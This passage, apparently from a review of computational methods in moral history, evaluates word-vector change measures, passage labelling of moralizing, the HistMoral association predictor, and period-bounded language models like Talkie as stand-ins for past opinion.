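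This criticism casts doubt on rankings of methods with similar scores and on any claim that a method works for all languages, since all four languages tested are European. It casts less doubt on the large gains since 2020. But even a perfect score would be limited evidence for moral history, because annotators rated only whether two uses were related in meaning. A word whose meaning stayed the same while attitudes toward what it describes reversed would count as stable.

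The few moral terms in the test were also difficult. *Virtus*, whose meaning shifted from manliness or courage to Christian virtue, was among the three hardest Latin words in both subtasks, and *fidelis* ("faithful") was among the three hardest to rank. The organisers found no general pattern in the difficult words. Two terms are too few to establish one, but they do show that good results on general vocabulary do not necessarily carry over to words like "virtue".

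### Tracing change to single sentences

A change score is more useful if researchers can see which sentences produced it. Jayatilleke and de Silva attempted this in their study of Sinhala. They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on their historical texts, averaged each word's token vectors by century, and measured the distance D between the averages of two centuries. They then left out one use at a time from the later century and recalculated the distance:

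impact of use k = D − D without use k

A positive impact means the use pulled the word away from its earlier average. They flagged the use with the largest impact and every use with at least half that impact, then removed the flagged uses and measured the distance again. Running the comparison backwards in time flags uses that later disappeared.

One of their examples is *guṇa*, which means "virtue" or "quality". In the fourteenth-century texts, writers use it to praise kings, princes and sages. In the fifteenth-century texts, writers also use it for the Buddha's loving-kindness and, in courtly poetry, for the beauty of heroines. Removing eleven sentences reduces the distance between the two centuries by 27 per cent. Jayatilleke and de Silva read these sentences and concluded that the sense had stayed the same while the objects of praise had become more varied. This variety could reflect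 a wider idea of who can be virtuous, but it could also arise because more love poetry survives from the fifteenth century. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the dated part of the corpus contains only 59 books.

Their general conclusion that a small set of influential uses drives much of the change does not follow from their figures. They flagged the uses that contributed most to the distance, 21,738 of 112,945 (19 per cent), but removing these reduced the average distance by only 8 per cent, from 0.0295 to 0.0272. The method also flags a use whenever the largest impact is positive, even if the centuries differ only by chance. Shuffling sentences between centuries would show how large an impact chance can produce. The procedure is still useful for finding sentences to read.

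### Predictions fixed in advance

Agrawal also made his Sanskrit study easier to check by fixing his predictions for the 21 documented shifts before training any vectors. This prevents a researcher from looking at a list of neighbours first and then finding a story to fit it. Nineteen of his predictions were correct. If each word had been equally likely to move either way, a result at least that good would occur by chance about once in 9,000 trials.

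The sizes of the movements are less convincing. The control word *deva*, which kept its meaning, moved by 0.159, at least as far as eight of the 19 words that moved in the predicted direction. *Vrata*, which changed from a divine command to a vow that people impose on themselves, moved by only 0.014. The overall result still holds if we count only the words that moved further than *deva*. All 11 went in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 trials. More control words would give a better idea of how far stable words usually move.

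This study also covers *guṇa* at a much earlier stage of its history, when its meaning changed from a cord or bowstring to a quality or virtue. The word moved by 0.251 in the predicted direction. Agrawal's examples of its new-sense anchors mean "inherent nature" and "defining attribute", so they concern qualities in general. The result supports the change from cord to quality, but it doesn't show when the word became a term of praise.

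Agrawal used one vector per word, and he blames this for one of the two failures. *Go* ("cow") also came to mean the earth, rays of light and speech in poetry, and a single vector can't represent all of these. His design would work equally well with token vectors. Before sorting any sentences, a historian could record predictions about which sense of "charity" will become more common and whether the score within each sense will rise.

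### Old sentences in a modern model

Most contextual models are trained mainly on recent text, and Schlechtweg and colleagues suspected that information from this text could mask real historical change. For example, a writer in the 1820s might have praised a man's good judgment with the sentence "He showed great discrimination in his treatment of the tenants." In a modern model's training text, "discrimination" appears near "treatment" mostly in accusations, so the model may group this use with those about injustice.

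Such mistakes distort a sense's average score as well as its share. If the injustice group for the 1820s contains misplaced uses of the word as praise, its average score starts too high and then falls as the old sense disappears. Writers would seem to have become harsher about unjust treatment when only the sorting had improved. The correction formula for sorting errors helps only if researchers estimate the error rate separately for each period, because a rate measured on recent sentences will probably be too low for old ones.

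Researchers can also prompt a model for words that could replace the target word in a sentence, a method listed in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026). If the model returns "prejudice" where a historian would expect "discernment", the historian can easily see the misreading. Phan-Tat and colleagues similarly recommend building new benchmarks by having a language model label sentences from many periods and experts check and correct the labels.

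Even without anachronism, a group of similar uses may not correspond to a sense. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova and colleagues, who applied change-detection systems to whole vocabularies and found that many high-scoring words reflected differences in topic or domain. The uses of "charity" might be grouped by source, with sermons in one group, newspapers in another, and both senses in each. The decomposition would then count a change in the number of sermons as a change in meaning. To check for this, a researcher can count each group's uses by genre and recalculate the sense shares within sermons alone. If those shares stay level while the overall shares change, the mix of texts is the more likely cause.

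### Labelling whole passages

Another approach is to judge whether a whole passage makes a moral argument instead of scoring single words. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, searched German texts for passages containing words such as "freedom", "fairness" or "guilt". They defined a moralizing passage as one that uses a moral value to support a stated or implied demand. In one passage that qualifies, the writer complains that a mayor keeps silent about child poverty while championing prestige projects, and calls for politicians to be held accountable. A description of how researchers collected data on child poverty would not count as moralizing under this definition.

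Only 21 per cent of the 11,503 passages were labelled as moralizing, whereas a count of moral words would have included all 11,503. The share ranged from 5.5 per cent in non-fiction books to 36.1 per cent in parliamentary debates. If a collection went from half debates and half non-fiction to one fifth debates and four fifths non-fiction, the overall share would fall from 20.8 to 11.6 per cent, even if the share within each genre stayed the same.

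Two trained annotators agreed fairly well on the basic distinction, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But people with more experience of the project labelled more passages as moralizing. In a set of 150 passages, student assistants applied the label to 23 or 24 per cent, experts to 38 per cent on average, and language models to 59 per cent. The best model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. Becker and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so current models may do better.

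A model that labels too many passages as moralizing could still show a trend correctly if its errors stayed constant over time. That is doubtful for historical text, because many of the errors that Becker and colleagues found came from neutral uses of words such as "duty", "moral" and "right". If writers once used "duty" more often in descriptions, a model would wrongly label more passages in older books as moralizing. Moralizing would then appear to decline because the use of "duty" had changed, which is the same problem that can make word counts misleading.

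Passage labels can, however, capture what a writer demands, which distances between words cannot. Becker and colleagues also had the models write out the demand in each passage, and human judges rated these statements 4.27 out of 5 for accuracy on average. An article in *The Liberator* and one in *De Bow's Review* might both put "slavery" near "cruel", but one demands abolition and the other demands that abolitionists leave the South alone. A model that identifies the demands correctly would place the two on opposite sides. Becker and colleagues have so far annotated only the German texts, so a study of American slavery would first need its own labelled passages from the period.

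## Estimating past moral judgments with trained predictors and models of old text

Seed-word methods assume that a word's distance from lists of virtues and vices reflects how people judge what it names. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the connection from people's answers instead. They trained a system, HistMoral, to predict which words make present-day people think of right and wrong, then applied it to American texts going back to the 1850s.

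### From word associations to moral scores

In a word-association test, people see a cue word and write down the first words that come to mind. A project called Small World of Words collected 100 responses to each of about 12,000 English cues between 2011 and 2018. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Moral Association Graph*, scored cues by how many of their responses were moral words, and found that the scores reflected people's moral beliefs in about half a dozen datasets. HistMoral uses the same kind of score. If a cue has T responses, of which M are moral words, P of them positive and N negative, then

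moral relevance = M / T

moral polarity = (P − N) / 2T + 1/2

The table gives two invented sets of responses to "smoking".

| | Responses | Moral | Positive | Negative | Relevance | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second group | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

A polarity of 0.5 is neutral. All of the second group's moral responses are negative, but it scores closer to neutral because fewer of its members thought of morality. A practice can therefore seem to gain approval when people have only stopped thinking of it in moral terms. Dividing by 2M instead of 2T would avoid this, giving 0.25 for the first group and 0 for the second.

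The moral words are 1,718 terms from two versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Ramezani and colleagues used modern pleasantness ratings to correct some of the words' positive or negative labels. For example, the dictionary lists "war" as a virtue word for loyalty, and they made it negative. They also left out 13 words with many non-moral uses, such as "family", "order" and "clean".

### Predicting the scores from text

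HistMoral estimates the scores for earlier decades in four steps:

1. For each decade, run the sentences through BERT, a contextual language model trained on modern text, and average each word's token vectors.
2. Link each word to up to 100 words that occur directly beside it more often than chance would predict, weighting the links by PPMI.
3. Train a network on the texts of the 2000s to predict the modern association scores from these vectors and links.
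4. Give the trained network the vectors and links of each earlier decade.

The network is a graph network, which combines information from linked words. In simplified form, each of its two layers computes

H′ = σ(A H W)

H has one row of numbers for each word, and these rows are initially the BERT vectors. A holds the link weights, including a link from each word to itself, so multiplying by A mixes each word's row with those of its neighbours. W holds the network's learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. If "smoking" is linked to "harmful" and "habit", its new row contains some of the information from both. The final version also connects each word's own BERT vector directly to its score.

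The researchers trained five networks and averaged their predictions. They used COHA from the 1850s to the 2000s, and separately *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

### How well it predicts modern answers

For words held out of training, predictions from COHA correlated with the actual association scores at 0.669 for relevance (937 words) and 0.675 for polarity (843 words). The correlations were similar for the *New York Times*, at 0.645 and 0.665. The predictions account for a little under half of the variation, which is good for a method that uses only text. The test is less informative about neutral words, because only 200 of the roughly 6,000 cues selected for the relevance data had no moral responses.

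Ramezani and colleagues also averaged the relevance scores within each of 117 categories, such as crimes, furniture and breeds of dog. HistMoral's ranking of the categories had a correlation of 0.744 with the human ranking, compared with 0.565 for the language model GPT-4o. This comparison gives HistMoral an advantage, because it had learned from the same association data and had probably trained on many of the words in the categories. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

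A word's relevance correlated only weakly with the pleasantness of its sentences (−0.140) and with the logarithm of its frequency (0.084). Polarity correlated with pleasantness at 0.445, so the two partly overlap. These correlations make it unlikely that HistMoral mostly measures pleasantness or frequency. But they compare different words as well as different decades, so they don't show that a word's score stays the same when that word becomes more common.

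The researchers also expected disease names to score high, because earlier work had found that people moralise illness. Disease names scored 2.24 standard deviations higher than random words. But the original Moral Foundations Dictionary lists "disease", "sick" and "contagious" as words for degradation, and the 13 exclusions include none of them. Someone who sees "cholera" and writes "disease" has therefore given a moral response by this definition, whether or not they blame the patient. Names of political leaders also scored 0.75 standard deviations higher than ordinary first names.

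### What a network trained on the 2000s can show about 1850

All the training answers come from people alive in the 2010s. HistMoral assumes that the contexts linked to moral associations today were also linked to them in 1850. That assumption can fail when a way of talking about morality disappears. Victorian preachers who attacked the theatre warned of "dissipation", a life of drink and idle pleasure. Today the word is more likely to describe the loss of heat. A network trained on modern uses may not associate "dissipation" with condemnation, so it could rate the theatre of the 1850s as morally neutral.

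BERT also introduces the anachronism that affects any modern encoder. Replacing it with models of the period is difficult because each separately trained model has its own coordinates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, mention a family of BERT-type models trained on newspapers, with cutoff dates between 1900 and 1963, but a network trained on vectors from the 2000s could not use theirs without some form of alignment.

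If older text fits the learned connection less well, predictions for early decades will tend to be closer to the average. Categories with high moral relevance would then seem to gain moral relevance over time. Diseases show such a rise, so their rise is weak evidence of a real change. This bias does not explain the decline in "supernatural beings", a category with high moral relevance. But that decline could have causes other than a change in people's views of God or the devil. Religious writing may have become a smaller part of the texts, and the category includes "alien", which usually meant a foreigner in the 1850s.

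Averaging the token vectors also mixes a word's senses. In the researchers' curve for "axis", moral relevance rises sharply in the 1940s, when the Axis was the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan. It peaks again in the 2000s, which the researchers think may reflect President George W. Bush's phrase "axis of evil" for Iran, Iraq and North Korea. In between, a larger share of the uses presumably concerned geometry or machinery. HistMoral correctly detects that the word appeared in moral arguments, but the curve does not track people's judgment of any one thing. Ramezani and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with personal names, since HistMoral cannot distinguish whether the name "Adolf" has itself become morally charged or only reflects judgments of Hitler.

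They did test whether the scores merely count nearby moral words. For each word c, they added up its normalised link weights to terms in the Moral Foundations Dictionary:

Ind(c) = Σ A(c, t), for all moral terms t

They call this indirect moralization. "Cigarettes" might score high because the word occurs near "law", even if people don't yet judge smoking morally. Across all words and decades, Ind correlated with HistMoral's relevance score at 0.53. The correlation was 0.083 for diseases and 0.036 for political figures, neither significantly different from zero. With only 54 observations for political figures, though, the true correlation for that group could be as high as 0.30. The researchers conclude that HistMoral captures direct moral associations. The test does show that the network's score depends on more than neighbouring words, but the rest of the score could come from BERT's modern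 associations instead of moral judgment.

The best evidence that HistMoral responds to historical change comes from wars. The researchers used a list of dated conflicts to compare the names of countries and peoples in wartime and peacetime decades. In wartime, moral relevance was higher (d = 0.15) and polarity more negative (d = 0.17), where d is the difference in standard deviations. The same network, trained on modern labels, scored every decade, so if "German" scores higher in the 1940s than in peacetime, the difference must come from the texts. The names also kept roughly the same referents, unlike "axis". But the effects are small, and war puts a country's name near words like "attack" even in a neutral report.

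Losing sides had more negative polarity than winning sides (d = 0.27), and the difference remained significant when the researchers controlled for general sentiment. Here too the text may describe suffering and defeat as well as blame. Their model predicted the loser correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

A result for consumer prices shows how context can be mistaken for judgment. Earlier experiments had found that people will pay less for things they consider immoral, but in the *New York Times* data, products whose polarity fell tended to become more expensive (correlation −0.144). When the researchers read some of the articles, they found writers discussing price rises in moral terms, for example in articles about energy and the environment. Such language may express anger about the price of a product, such as gasoline, rather than a moral objection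 to the product itself.

In a supplement, Ramezani and colleagues compared their scores with a series of Gallup surveys and reported that moral associations increased as public concern about the issues grew. This result supports the relevance score more than the polarity score, because people can worry about drugs out of either condemnation or pity. The result supports the method mainly for recent decades, when the learned connection is most likely to hold.

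In 1910 Grace Kent and Aaron Rosanoff published the responses of 1,000 people to 100 cue words, including "tobacco", "religion" and "thief". A researcher could calculate M/T from those responses and use it to check HistMoral's scores for the same decade. The list is too short to validate the whole system, but a large disagreement over "tobacco" would be informative.

### Models trained only on old text

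A period-bounded model is a language model trained only on text written before a stated date. It needs no modern association scores, and researchers can ask it about an act described in plain words, as the fixed-act test requires. For example, they can ask about a man courting another man without deciding what "gay" meant at the time.

In 2024 the psychologist Michael Varnum and three colleagues proposed using models of old text in behavioural science. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) describe how the models would act as simulated participants, whose answers might approximate those of people who are no longer alive. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 is a poor substitute, because the model may still use what it has learned about later events.

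Talkie, one of the largest of these models, has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM is smaller, with 7.24 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens of training text that stops at 1913. They also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946.

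Keeping later text out is difficult. A library catalogue may give the wrong date for a book, or a reprint of an old novel may have a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues trained a filter to find anachronisms, but Talkie still knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues look for such leaks by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of 2,344 dated events:

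surprise = −log₂ p(text) / length of the text in bytes

Surprise increases for events after the cutoff in the period-bounded models but stays comparatively flat in a modern model. This comparison can reveal leaked facts but is less likely to reveal leaked attitudes, since a modern preface can condemn slavery without mentioning a datable event.

Training a model to hold a conversation can also bring in modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers, and trained Talkie further on conversations with another Claude model. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. An earlier, smaller version spoke in listicles after this process. A model that learns to answer from etiquette books may also sound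 stricter than most people were. Luo and colleagues avoided modern wording by limiting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

A cutoff date is also only an upper limit. TypewriterLM's text, nearly 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's library, goes back to 1700 and mostly dates from the nineteenth century, so the model's answers do not represent opinion in 1913. The mixture of dates can hide change when researchers compare two models. Suppose a model has a 1946 cutoff, and writers' judgments of a practice average +0.20 in the four fifths of its text that dates from before 1914 and −0.40 in the remaining fifth. If the model's answers followed the average of its text, it would score +0.08, while a model that stopped at 1913 would score +0.20. The comparison would show a fall of 0.12, although writers'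 judgments had fallen by 0.60.

### Tests against old texts

Naming a year and a type of writer in the question may reduce this mixing. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions that do this, with answers drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way. One of the wrong answers, taken from a British colonial report of 1882, credits Macaulay. A study of slavery similarly needs a model that can distinguish an abolitionist's views from a planter's.

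The table gives the percentage of questions for which a model assigned the highest probability to a correct answer. The "modern twin" has the same design as Talkie but was trained on web text.

| Model | Filling gaps in old texts | Writing from a given viewpoint | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie before conversation training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie after conversation training | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
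| Modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |

Training on old text clearly helps, since the first and last models differ mainly in their training text. But the scores in the middle column, which matters most for moral opinions, are less impressive than they look, because each question has only three to seven wrong answers and guessing would score roughly 13 to 25 per cent. When the models had to write their own answers, the historical ones could not match commercial models. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is fully persuasive yet. They also note doubts about whether a model of texts is also a model of their writers' minds.

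### Talkie's moral verdicts and the people who read them

*Time Machine Experiments*, published in September 2026, used Talkie to study people living today. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 British and American participants to talk with either Talkie or the modern model GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts. One item was an unfinished sentence about a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for both of them. It had one blank for the verdict and another for the reason.

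Before and after using either Talkie or GPT-5.5, participants rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Ratings for people today hardly changed. The gap in favour of the past, which reflects the illusion of moral decline, disappeared in the Talkie group. It shrank by 0.79 points more than in the GPT-5.5 group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15).

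This is good evidence that talking with Talkie changes what people believe about the past, at least for a few minutes, but not that their new beliefs are more accurate. The researchers chose 12 contested topics, including abortion, interracial marriage and spanking, and the two models gave opposing answers on ten of them. Someone who reads Talkie's answer against interracial marriage may think less of people in 1930 generally, but the answer is weak evidence of how honest those people were.

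Yakura and colleagues set out four conditions that such an experiment must meet. They warn that interacting with a period-bounded model does not establish what people of the period believed. The conditions are just as useful for researchers studying past morality.

| Condition | What has to hold | How a moral study could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | the texts support the claim about the period | published authors stand in for everyone |
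| Temporal integrity | no later information enters any part of the system | a modern judge rewards modern attitudes during training |
| Interaction specification | researchers document what they asked and how they chose the answers | they show only the most shocking answer |
| Comparative attribution | the comparison isolates the effect of the cutoff date | the older model is also smaller and less coherent |

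Their own study only partly meets the last condition, as they acknowledge, because Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size, style and ability as well as date. Talkie's modern twin would be a fairer comparison. The third condition matters because small changes in wording altered the answers. Talkie answered as if "For a woman to end a pregnancy" meant childbirth until the researchers added "deliberately". When they prompted it for a reason with "because", it often repeated its verdict, so they used "The reason is that" instead. They drew 25 answers to each item and normally chose one from the majority side. The answers on euthanasia and physical punishment were split.

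### Checking the verdicts against old polls

Eight of the twelve items came from early Gallup questions, so the researchers could compare Talkie's verdicts with public opinion. The verdicts matched the poll majority on five of the eight. The researchers also report the result without the abortion item, five of seven, because the 1962 poll asked about specific cases and their item did not.

This result cannot show that Talkie represents past opinion. Coin tosses would get at least five of eight items right 36 per cent of the time, and at least five of seven 23 per cent of the time. With five successes in eight, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent. The polls also date from 1936 to 1969, so a model that perfectly reproduced the opinions of 1930 could disagree with some of them. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a check on the model's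 voice, not as a test against opinion in its own period.

A larger test is feasible. If the true rate of agreement were 62.5 per cent, the rate observed, a study would need about 120 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from guessing. A model whose training text ends in 1946 would suit Gallup's questions of the late 1930s and early 1940s better than Talkie does. Researchers would have to remove published poll results from that text so that the model could not repeat them.

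The eight-item check appears to be the only published comparison of a period-bounded model's moral verdicts with archival polls. Newer work on surveys concerns modern models. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) compares sixteen of them with results from older surveys and from 250 questions in polls conducted in October and early November 2026. All the models had finished training before the new polls began, so they could not have memorised the results. Talkie should not have memorised any Gallup results either, provided its training data contains no text from after its cutoff date.

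Researchers would also need to compare percentages, because the majority view can stay the same while opinion shifts a long way. If 90 per cent of the public oppose a practice in one poll and 60 per cent in the next, a verdict of "wrong" matches both. Sampling one model repeatedly doesn't solve this by itself. If Talkie calls an act wrong in 20 of 25 draws, that describes the spread of its own answers, and nobody has shown that 80 per cent of the public held the same view. In the 1946 study, researchers could ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer, then check whether its estimates rise and fall with the polls when the question names a different year.
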